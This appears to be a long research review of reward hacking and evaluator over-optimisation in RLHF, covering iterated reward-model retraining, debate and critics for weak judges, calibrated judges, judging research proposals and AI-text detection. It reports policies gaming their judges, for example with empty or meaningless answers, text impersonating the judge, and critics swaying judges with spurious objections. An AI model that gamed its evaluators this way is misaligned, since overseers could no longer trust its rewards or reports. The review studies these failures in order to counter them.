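If the evaluator isn't retrained, the policy's training can go wrong suddenly, even when the evaluator does well on a fixed test. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied verifiers, which compare a policy's answer to a maths problem with the known correct answer. Hand-written rules almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject about 14% of correct ones, for example because they don't recognise that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same. The researchers therefore had a small language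 model recheck every answer the rules rejected. This raised the trained policy's average score on six maths benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%.

They then fine-tuned the small model to make it a better verifier. It recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%, and accepted fewer wrong ones. But after about 450 training steps, the policy's reward surged. Scores from GPT-4o, which served as an oracle and agreed closely with human graders, did not rise to match and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or long, meaningless text. Training eventually collapsed, and even the best version saved during training scored only 55.6%.

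Huang and colleagues also tested a frozen verifier that did not fail this way. It gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's throughout training. They suspect that written reasoning gives a policy more to manipulate.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar collapse with a much larger judge, which had 72 billion parameters and a prompt that included the correct answer. The judge kept accepting the policy's responses even after they had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and consisted of phrases that introduce a solution without giving one.

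To try to fix this, the researchers generated 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it as wrong. They added these to 160,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned a smaller judge with 7 billion parameters. Its false-positive rate on ten empty responses averaged 12.6% before fine-tuning, 1.1% after training on the ordinary examples alone, and 0.1% with the added ones. Most of the drop in the average therefore came from ordinary training, although the added examples also cut the worst rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. The judge's agreement with human graders improved with ordinary training and hardly changed with the added examples. These tests used a fixed list of responses, while a policy in training can search for others that fool the judge.

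To study which verifier errors a policy exploits, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, used a task where they could compute the true reward exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why an access rule allowed or blocked a request, by citing the features of the request that mattered. One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, and didn't penalise irrelevant ones. The policy learned to cite more and more features. Its score from this verifier reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true score to 0.871.

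Other flaws did much less damage. An AI judge that made some errors but mostly ranked explanations correctly worked about as well as the exact reward. Before any training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier ranked the worse of two explanations higher and whether it tended to overrate explanations. These measurements and a short pilot run predicted the kind of failure that followed but not its size. New labels are therefore probably most useful on answers that the current reward model overrates and that the policy can easily produce.

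### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether retraining supplies such labels. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. Each round had four steps:

1. The current policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model, with 7 billion parameters, picks the better answer in each pair.
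3. The researchers train a new reward model, with 70 million parameters, on these comparisons.
4. They train a policy with 410 million parameters against the new reward model for 6,000 steps.

They ran four rounds with eight random seeds per setting, except for one setting with four. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions with both reward models. They also varied three parts of the procedure:

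| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for training the reward model | The newest; a sample of the same size from all rounds; all of them | Using all of them worked best |
| Reward model that scores the policy | The newest; the mean score of all so far; the lowest score from any of them; one model with their averaged weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters |
| Policy at the start of each round | The original; last round's final policy; a blend of last round's starting and final policies | The original was safest |

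When they used all the comparisons and restarted from the original policy, the gap between the two scores shrank each round. The gold score also improved, but only slightly after the third round. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round in every setting.

The difference was clearest when the policy moved far from its starting point. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL distance passed about 200. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at that distance if the policy had restarted from the original policy, regardless of which comparisons were used to train the reward model.

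One of these settings separates the effect of newer labels from that of more labels. When Wolf and colleagues used only the newest comparisons, the fourth reward model had 1,000 of them, as many as the first, and the policy started from the same place. The only important change was that the comparisons now covered answers from a policy that had already trained against a reward model. This change prevented the crash, although this is the setting with only four seeds.

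Pooling the comparisons from all rounds helped further, but by the fourth round it also increased the training set from 1,000 comparisons to 4,000. A sample of 1,000 drawn from all four rounds did only slightly better than the newest 1,000. Most of the benefit of pooling therefore seems to come from having more labels rather than from keeping data on earlier exploits. If retrained reward models had stopped detecting those exploits and policies had returned to them, the mixed sample should have had a larger advantage.

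Larger reward models, with 160 million parameters, generally did better. Combining several reward models also helped more at this size, and taking their mean or lowest score nearly matched the results of pooling all the comparisons.

Restarting the policy each round mattered a great deal. A policy that carried over from one round to the next over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Policies trained with the same sampling method but restarted each round kept improving. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to recover to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. If a policy hardly ever writes a good answer, even an accurate reward model has few good answers to reward. Blending the previous round's starting and final policies gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still did not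 recover.

Restarting throws away what the policy learned in earlier rounds, which might partly explain the small gains after round three. Those small gains also don't prove that the process had settled. Wolf and colleagues point out that the convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues doesn't apply here, because a small change in the reward model can lead to a very different policy.

### Updating the evaluator at every step

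A developer can also update the evaluator throughout training, if labels are available that often. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this to train small student models to imitate GPT-5 Chat. Ma and colleagues later added a pool of old answers to their method, generative adversarial distillation. The discriminator's training always counts the teacher's answer as better than the student's, so every new student answer comes with a label.

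For comparison, they trained a discriminator on the answers of a student that had stopped learning, then froze the discriminator and trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the reward with answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. When the student and discriminator trained together, the student showed no such behaviour over thousands of steps.

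The co-trained students also performed well. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, scored 52.1 on the main test with GPT-4o as the grader, compared with 51.7 for the teacher. But the discriminator needed a warm-up period. Without one, a student with 7 billion parameters scored 49.0 instead of 50.8, slightly below the 49.2 it reached by copying the teacher's answers. Each reported result also comes from the saved version with the highest grade among those with answers of acceptable length, so the scores don't show how a student would perform if training stopped without that check.

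The discriminator measures how much an answer resembles the teacher's, which is a good guide to quality only while the teacher is better. *Cooper* uses correctness instead, on maths problems. At each step, a rule-based checker identifies one of the policy's answers as correct, and a language model rewrites it to reach a wrong result. The reward model then trains to prefer the correct version. The checker misses more than a third of correct answers, but 96% of the answers it accepts are correct, so the labels are reliable.

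| How the policy's reward was computed | Average accuracy on five maths tests |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.9% |
| Frozen reward model | 38.9% |
| Rules alone | 57.5% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.0% |

With the frozen reward model, test accuracy collapsed around step 120, while the rewards rose almost to their maximum. Updating the reward model prevented this, but the final policy was only half a percentage point better than one trained with just the rules that supplied the reward model's labels. The pattern was the same with a second small language model.

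The frozen reward model scored 89.4% on a standard test of verifiers before the policy exploited it, and the updated one stayed at about 89.7% throughout training. The scores are nearly identical because the test uses a fixed set of answers, while the updates trained the reward model on the answers this policy was producing.

### Retraining without new human labels

Many tasks have neither an answer checker nor a better model to imitate. For these tasks, Shi, Huang and colleagues tried to create labels from the policy's own progress (*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, 2025). They trained a policy against the reward model, then retrained the reward model on pairs of the policy's old and new answers, assuming the new ones were better.

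AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with a reference model's. After two rounds, the policy's length-corrected win rate on this test had risen from 23.1% to 54.1%, compared with 47.2% after three rounds of similar training with a frozen reward model. The reward model's score on RewardBench, which tests how well reward models rank answers, also rose from 84.7 to 87.0. Nearly all of this gain was on reasoning questions, where its score rose from 86.4 to 95.7.

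The assumption behind these labels is partly circular, because the new answers count as better only because the policy was trained to score highly on the old reward model. If that model overrates long answers, the policy's answers get longer, and retraining then treats the longer ones as better. Shi and colleagues discard a pair when the old reward model scores the old answer much higher, and stop if no new policy beats its predecessor in at least 60% of comparisons. But the old reward model also judges those comparisons, so neither safeguard can detect an error it already makes. The researchers warn that over-optimisation may occur if the rounds continue indefinitely.

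Developers can also look for a reward model's errors before the policy finds them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) used a second model to search for poor answers that the reward model scored highly, then added them to the reward model's training data. Policies trained against the resulting reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as in ordinary RLHF, but their best quality was only slightly higher. The main benefit was to delay over-optimisation.

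Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, altered copies of answers from existing human preference data, for example by adding spelling errors or an unrelated sentence. They penalised the reward model whenever a copy outscored the original. This needs no new human judgments, because such changes don't make an answer better. Training on one kind of alteration often failed to protect against others, but combining several kinds protected against more of them. Using the resulting reward models in RLHF reduced exploitation and produced better-aligned policies. However, the method covers only the kinds of error its designers think of, and a policy may find others.

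Baldo and colleagues report the clearest negative result. In their clinical counselling runs, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In creative writing, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic". To counter this, they had a language model read 32 recent answers every five training steps and describe any behaviour the reward model seemed to encourage. A judge then checked every answer for these behaviours, and each one found lowered the reward. The "Okay" replies spread just as fast as before until a penalty specifically covered them.

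Late in training, average quality on the counselling benchmark was 3.84 with these penalties and 3.39 without them. Baldo and colleagues then retrained the reward model on the behaviours they had discovered and trained a policy against the new version. The policy still exploited it, and adding the penalties still improved the results. Retraining on exploits from one run evidently didn't protect the reward model in the next. This is consistent with the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, in which over-optimisation remained after every round.

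### Why didn't the reward models get worse?

Even so, most of these results look better than the theory in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* would suggest. That theory predicts that retraining can strengthen a reward model's errors if the policy's training leaves out the steering term, and none of the methods above included one. But they differ from the simulations behind the theory in several ways:

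| Experiment | Source of labels | Data for each update | Policy after each update | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation by Gauthier and colleagues | True utility | 50 most recent outputs | Continues | Approached the best point, then drifted away |
| Wolf and colleagues, safest setting | Gold model | All rounds | Restarts | Less over-optimisation each round |
| Wolf and colleagues, continuing policy | Gold model | Sample from all rounds | Continues | Did not recover after round two |
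| Chi and colleagues | Teacher's answers | Current batch | Continues | Stable for thousands of steps |
| *Cooper* | Answer checker | Current batch | Continues | No collapse |
| Shi and colleagues | Assumption that newer is better | Newest pairs and some earlier ones | Continues, with a restart after two updates | Improved |

Label quality can't be the whole explanation, because the labels in the simulation were perfect. What the labels compare may matter more. In the invented example, an answer's utility peaks at y = 2 and the reward model can learn only a single slope. The reward model failed because all the policy's answers had the same y and it learned from their absolute scores. If the policy's answers are at y = 3 and the reward model instead learns from a comparison with a teacher's answer at y = 2, the label favors the teacher's answer. The reward model then learns that a smaller y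 is better and pushes the policy back toward 2.

Comparing two of the policy's own answers can also work, as long as they differ. But if the policy has lost its variety, its answers are nearly identical and comparing them provides little information. That would help explain why the continuing policy didn't recover in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Learning from comparisons doesn't guarantee that retraining will work, however, since Gauthier and colleagues extend their theory to reward models trained on pairs.

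Capacity is another possible explanation, because widening the reward model largely prevented collapse in the simulation. The reward models in the four-round experiment had a hundredth as many parameters as the gold model, yet retraining still improved them. They may have been large enough for the fairly simple answers of a small policy. Parameter counts alone can't settle this, because they don't show whether the reward model can represent the differences between the answers the policy actually produces.

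The evidence for keeping old data is weaker. Old data helped when it increased the total number of comparisons, but Wolf and colleagues avoided the crash without it, and Chi and colleagues trained their discriminator only on current answers. However, both experiments may have been too short for an old exploit to return.

Restarting the policy has the best direct support, because otherwise similar runs succeeded with it and failed without it. Restarting prevents drift from accumulating over several rounds. But Chi and colleagues never restarted their students during the main training. They updated the discriminator at every step, so a student had little time to exploit an error before the next correction. Frequent updates aren't enough on their own, though, because the simulation refitted its reward model after every five new outputs and still failed.

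My best guess would be hard to test with the existing results, because the experiments changed several of these conditions at once. The experiments also differ in length. The simulation ran for 4,000 rounds and at first moved towards the best point, whereas Wolf and colleagues stopped after four rounds.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A larger version of the four-round experiment could separately vary four conditions: whether the gold labels are accurate or favour long answers, whether the reward model is small or much larger, whether it trains on new comparisons or a mixture from all rounds, and whether the policy restarts or continues. The number of comparisons would have to stay the same throughout, so that keeping old data didn't also increase the amount of data.

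These four choices give 16 combinations, or 128 runs with eight seeds each. In the original experiment, a four-round run took about 35 hours on one GPU, and scoring the results took another 18. At that rate, the new experiment would need about 6,800 GPU-hours, plus extra time for the larger reward models. At least some runs should continue well beyond four rounds, since shorter runs could miss a slow decline.

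After each round, the researchers would measure how often the reward model and the unbiased gold model agreed on pairs of the current policy's answers. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

- If capacity is decisive, agreement should fall mainly with the small reward models, even when the labels are accurate.
- If old data are decisive, it should fall mainly when the reward model trains only on new comparisons, and the reward model should also misjudge answers from earlier policies.
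- If restarts are decisive, continuing policies should do badly even with large reward models and accurate labels.
- If label quality is decisive, the biased labels should cause a decline in every setting, although the reward model may still agree with those labels.

A further test would show whether a failed run with a continuing policy had damaged the reward model or only the policy. The researchers could use the run's final reward model to train a fresh copy of the original policy. If the fresh policy did well, the reward model was still sound and the old policy had become stuck. If it went wrong in the same way, the reward model was no longer valid.

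## Can a learned evaluator keep pace with a stronger system?

Retraining a reward model helps only if the new labels are correct, and correct labels get harder to obtain as the policy improves. Once the policy writes better proofs or research plans than the people hired to grade them can, its developers may have to rely on a weaker model to do the grading, such as last year's release.

The main reason for optimism is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Finding two factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. An evaluator that can't solve a problem may therefore still recognise a good solution.

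A learned evaluator may fall behind a stronger generator because it was trained on older answers and has never seen the kind a better model writes. The two systems may also share errors. Suppose a generator and an AI judge each solve 80% of a set of maths problems, and the judge checks an answer by solving the problem itself. If their errors are independent, the judge is wrong on only a fifth of the problems the generator gets wrong, and even then their wrong answers will rarely match, so it rejects most of the generator's mistakes. But if both learned the same misconceptions, they give the same wrong answers to the same problems, and the judge accepts every mistake. The judge solves 80% of the problems in both cases, so its test score doesn't show whether it shares the generator's errors.

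Training makes this worse because it removes the errors that the judge detects. Suppose a policy gives 100 wrong answers, and the judge rejects 90 of them with 90% probability and the other 10 with 10% probability, for about 82 rejections in total. Training then eliminates nine-tenths of the easily detected errors and none of the others. Of the 19 wrong answers that remain, the judge rejects about 9, or 48%. The policy has improved a great deal, but the judge's validity has fallen. If training continues, the policy can start producing more of the errors that the judge misses, and the quality of its answers then falls too.

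### How quickly judges go out of date

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how well judges trained on older models' answers evaluate those of newer models. They fine-tuned three open models to judge responses to competition maths problems with known answers. In each test, the judge saw one correct and one incorrect response from the same generator. It got credit only if it picked the correct one in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The "weak" generators, such as Gemma 2 9B, solved 17–26% of the problems, and the newer or larger "strong" ones, such as Llama 3.3 70B, solved 42–50%.

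These are the results on new questions for one of the three training methods, which teaches the judge both to imitate correct verdicts and to prefer them to incorrect ones:

| Judge | Answers it trained on | Accuracy on weak generators (%) | Accuracy on strong generators (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 30.8 | 27.8 |
| | Weak | 58.5 | 55.3 |
| | Strong | 57.6 | 59.3 |
| Ministral 8B | None | 33.8 | 29.1 |
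| | Weak | 56.7 | 53.3 |
| | Strong | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | None | 40.8 | 38.0 |
| | Weak | 71.4 | 65.2 |
| | Strong | 68.5 | 71.1 |

Judges trained on weak answers were less accurate when they had to judge strong ones. This change in accuracy, called "future-proofing", ranged from −0.9 to −6.2 percentage points across all judges and training methods. Judges did better on strong answers if they had trained on strong answers instead of weak ones. This gain, called the "refresh advantage", ranged from 0.3 to 7.6 points and averaged about 4.

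The refresh advantage is a better measure of ageing than the drop on strong answers. Judges trained on weak answers did worse on strong ones by an average of 3.6 points, but judges with no fine-tuning also did worse, by an average of 3.5. Most of the drop may therefore have nothing to do with outdated training. Strong generators' mistakes may instead be harder to spot.

Updating a judge did little harm to its performance on older answers. Judges trained on strong answers scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher on weak answers than judges trained on those weak answers. This is mild evidence against cycling.

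Singh, Xu and colleagues also took judges trained on weak answers and trained them further on strong ones. They conclude that this makes a judge more balanced, because its accuracy on the two kinds of answer becomes more equal. But accuracy on strong answers rose by only 3.3 points for one judge and 0.7 for another, and did not rise for the third. Training from scratch on strong answers raised it by 4.3 to 7.0 points. For two of the judges, the better balance came partly from doing worse on weak answers. The comparison somewhat disadvantages continued training, which made one pass through the strong answers, while training from scratch made three.

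New questions often hurt judges' performance more than new generators did. Judges did up to 10.2 points worse on questions not seen in training than on familiar questions with new answers, possibly because they partly memorise the solutions to the training questions. In a second test, which used multiple-choice questions on many subjects, the refresh advantage was smaller, at 1.3 to 4.4 points.

These figures probably understate the problem for a judge that supplies a training reward, because none of the generators had trained against the judges. Singh, Xu and colleagues also excluded each judge's own base model from the generators, because earlier studies had found that models struggle to judge their own answers and tend to favor them. This made the comparison cleaner but removed the most obvious source of shared errors.

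### Training a policy against a weaker judge

One way to help a weaker evaluator is to train the generator to produce output that is easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues did this in 2024 with a "prover–verifier game", in which they repeatedly trained a model to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that this method is designed to make reasoning readable and doesn't directly optimise for true conclusions.

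Another way is to give the judge an assistant with an incentive to find mistakes. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 and called it debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested it by training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. They never updated the judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the held-out problems by itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

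In the ordinary setup, the policy wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of favorable votes. In the debate setup, a second copy of the policy saw the solution and wrote a critique before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes favored the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both roles used the same weights and learned at the same time. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

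Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's verdicts also matched the correct answers less and less. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the match between verdicts and correct answers held up for much longer, and accuracy stayed close to its peak. The peak was also slightly higher:

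| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. The lasting accuracy may matter more than the extra two points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

Debate still relies on co-adaptation, but the critic adapts instead of the judge. In preliminary experiments, a critic that did not learn alongside the solver gave results no better than the judge alone. This suggests that an evaluator could sometimes stay frozen, provided that something else keeps finding the generator's new mistakes and explaining them to the evaluator.

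But the critic can also exploit the judge. When Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of critiques, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favored lengthy arguments. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think models trained with debate will probably exploit the judge unless developers add some such restriction. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to sway the judge with spurious objections.

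Kenton and colleagues tested for continued progress by pairing each saved solver and critic with opponents from 5% of the training run earlier and later. After about 40% of training, neither side was clearly improving, and the results showed no obvious cycling. The test could have missed a slower cycle because it only compared versions so close together in training.

Slower learning may also explain part of the stability, because a policy that changes more slowly takes longer to find a judge's weaknesses. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two roles in balance, and only about half of each batch trained the solver.

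### When does a critic help?

Elasky and colleagues studied the same question without training any models. A stronger model solved a programming or logic problem, and a weaker one judged whether the solution was correct. In one condition, the stronger model argued for its own answer. In the other, a critic based on the same stronger model could agree or disagree with that answer, and the judge saw both arguments. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to verdicts on correct and incorrect solutions.

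| Task | Stronger model (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

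The first and third pairs have almost the same gap in solving problems, about 9 points, but the critic helped only the first, so this gap doesn't explain the pattern. According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at making this distinction, and the judge checked solutions much less often once a critic was present. With only five pairs, this explanation remains a hypothesis, but developers could test both conditions on a few labelled examples before relying on a critic.

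Where the critic helped, it mainly helped the judge reject wrong solutions. The judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its rejection rate for correct ones hardly changed. This is useful for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the policy to repeat it.

Further rounds of argument didn't help in these tests. Kenton and colleagues also found that a rebuttal didn't help their normal judge. But when they prevented the judge from reasoning at length, a rebuttal kept the judge's verdicts accurate for longer. The extra round may therefore be worthwhile mainly for judges that can't check much by themselves.

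### A judge that stayed calibrated

An evaluator could also cope with a changing policy by giving calibrated probabilities. An evaluator is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it rates as 80% likely to be correct are correct. It can then give unfamiliar answers less confident scores, so that training doesn't reward them as strongly.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, built such a judge from a 27-billion-parameter model. They adjusted its probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and then froze it. They used it to train Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller policy, on maths problems for 100 steps. The policy's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. It reached 76.9% when trained on the answer key instead, and 72.8% when trained on random rewards.

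Throughout the run, the judge's average score stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy, so on average it never overrated the policy's answers. Its calibration error on those answers, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual accuracy, was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used the same underlying model in the standard way.

This shows that calibration can hold when the policy changes, but the judge was about 15 times larger than the policy and came from the researchers' own company. The run was also short. The frozen evaluators in *Cooper* and in the experiments by Huang, Zeng and colleagues failed only after more than 100 steps, although steps aren't directly comparable between experiments.

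Harder problems did upset the calibration. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy only on problems it mostly failed, the judge gave its answers an average probability of 28%, while just 17% were correct. The policy still improved, to 74.1%, but training on the answer key brought it to 75.3%. (The difference is within the noise.)

Bayes' rule explains why this can happen even if the judge is as good as before at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the calibration data, 36% of answers were correct, which means odds of 0.56 to 1. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the evidence behind it must multiply the odds by about 7. The same evidence should lead to a probability of 59% if only 17% of answers are correct, and 95% if 72% are. A frozen judge reports 80% in every case, so its scores will tend to be too high on hard problems and too low on easy ones. Correcting this requires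 some labels from the new set of problems, and Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that about a hundred would be enough.

A judge can also learn only so much by reading. Because this judge couldn't run code, only 74% of the programming solutions it rated above 90% before calibration were correct.

### Choosing between answers to the same prompt

A judge can look accurate on average and still give a poor training signal. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The correlation between its scores and the reference scores was 0.47 across all answers, which many teams would find acceptable, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer with the highest score captured 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6%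 of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The two correlations differ because some prompts lead to better answers than others. The judge's scores and the reference scores both tend to be higher on those prompts, which raises the overall correlation but doesn't help anyone choose between answers to the same prompt. It also contributes nothing to training with methods such as the one Agnihotri and Kapoor used, which reward each answer by comparing it with the policy's other answers to the same prompt.

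The judge also gave both answers the same score in two-thirds of comparisons. Asking it directly which of two answers was better raised the captured improvement from 21% to 61% in a test, although some of the pairs in that test were very easy.

That advantage may not last through training. When Kenton and colleagues trained a policy on a judge's rewards, the policy learned to exploit the judge even faster if the judge saw two solutions side by side than if it saw one at a time. The judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Landesberg tested only fixed sets of answers, so no generator was learning to exploit such preferences.

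### Judging research proposals

In maths and programming, researchers can check whether the judge was right. Research proposals are harder to check because nobody knows how well a proposal will work until someone carries it out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. The researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% at first, where 50% is chance. It reached 68% for judgments they were confident about after discussing them in pairs.

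The final test contains 92 pairs in which the experts' scores differed clearly. Baig and colleagues estimate that another expert would agree with 77% of these labels. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%, and almost all the others scored close to chance. The models close to chance included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the results can't reliably rank the models. They do suggest that a model can be very capable at other tasks and still judge proposals poorly. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the LessWrong forum, one reader objected that neither the experts nor the model had enough resources to form a considered opinion. By this reader's estimate, the experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and the model used little text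 to reason and couldn't search the web.

The models may also have the same difficulty as the judge in Landesberg's experiment. Fable 5 was right on 69% of 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different research questions. If all 74 are among the 92 pairs, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18, where both proposals addressed the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that in same-question pairs, models give too much weight to how directly a proposal answers the question.

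Checking may not be easier than producing here. *rTaste* (2026) had language models propose inexpensive experiments and then judge their own proposals, and found that they were worse at judging than at proposing. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), by contrast, models ran a series of experiments on eight AI research problems and saw each result before designing the next experiment. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, outperformed the best human expert attempts, reaching the same scores with less than half the compute. The tasks differed, but the comparison suggests that models can make good research decisions when they get feedback from experiments.

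### What each kind of task allows

Where a program or an answer key can check the results, a weaker evaluator doesn't have to keep pace unaided. Its owners can run the check on a sample of new answers, see when the evaluator's accuracy drops, and retrain it. The shelf-life experiments suggest that skipping an update lowers accuracy by a few percentage points when the generator isn't trained against the evaluator. Accuracy can fall much further when the generator is trained against it.

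Some tasks have no such check, but a critic can still point to a specific flaw, such as a missing step in a proof or a claim that a long document contradicts. Debate is promising for these tasks if the critic is better than the judge at finding errors and the judge verifies the critic's claims. But the evidence comes from maths, programming and logic puzzles, where researchers could check the judge's verdict. An unfounded objection may be much harder to dismiss when the question is whether a summary is fair.

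There is little reason to expect a learned evaluator to keep up where experts often disagree and results take months. Even finding out whether it has fallen behind takes a lot of expert time. Measuring its agreement with experts to within 5 percentage points requires about 400 pairs. At ten minutes per proposal, one expert would need more than 130 hours to read all 800 proposals, and would have to start again with new ones when the next generator came out.

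## Can machine-written text still be detected?

Owners of a text detector rarely lack labeled examples, because they can have language models write as many as they like and can safely treat nearly anything published before 2022 as human. But the text they have to judge may differ from both kinds of example. A student may run an essay through a rewriting tool or use a model that came out last week. People's own writing also changes, and recent text that is certainly human is hard to find.

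### How detectors work

Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) describe how their company, Pangram Labs, trains one. For each human text, a language model writes a "mirror" on the same topic and of about the same length, so that the detector can't rely on differences in topic or length. The company then runs the detector on a large collection of human text, finds the passages it wrongly flags as machine-written, and adds them and their mirrors to the training data.

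Other detectors need no labelled examples. They use a language model to measure how predictable each word of a passage is. Language models tend to choose likely words, so very predictable text probably came from a machine. DetectGPT changes a few words and measures how much less likely the text becomes, while Binoculars compares the predictions of two language models.

Another classifier can also combine several such scores. This can improve accuracy on unaltered text, but the most accurate combinations may also lose the most accuracy when someone paraphrases the text.

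Every detector gives each text a score and flags those above a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of human texts it flags, and the detection rate is the share of machine texts it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

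A low false positive rate matters most when a verdict can lead to an accusation. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, 500 of them machine-written, using a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. The detector flags 450 machine-written essays and 95 human-written ones, so about one in six flagged students is innocent.

### The best possible detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that applies to every detector. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine text, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of texts. TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no texts in common.

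The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its detection rate can't exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. At a false positive rate of x, the detection rate is at most x + TV, or 1 if that is smaller. The area under this line gives the limit:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, the AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, and a detector that flags 1% of human texts catches at most 21% of machine texts. Catching 90% at that false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

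Sadasivan and colleagues expect the total variation distance between human and machine text to shrink as language models improve. They found that larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to human text. They measured this crudely, by sorting all tokens into five groups, because the true distance is extremely hard to estimate.

The same limit also implies that TV must be large if a good detector exists. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) found in *Hitting a Moving Target* that Pangram's detector caught 96% of ordinary machine-written scientific abstracts and flagged almost no human ones, so TV for that kind of text is at least about 0.96. The limit therefore doesn't yet constrain detectors, at least on text that nobody has tried to disguise. One likely reason is that developers train chatbots to give answers people prefer, which doesn't require matching the distribution of human writing.

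### Many passages from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues argue in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that detection remains possible with enough text from the same source, even if the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text becomes small. The TV between sets of 100 independent passages is much larger than the TV between single passages.

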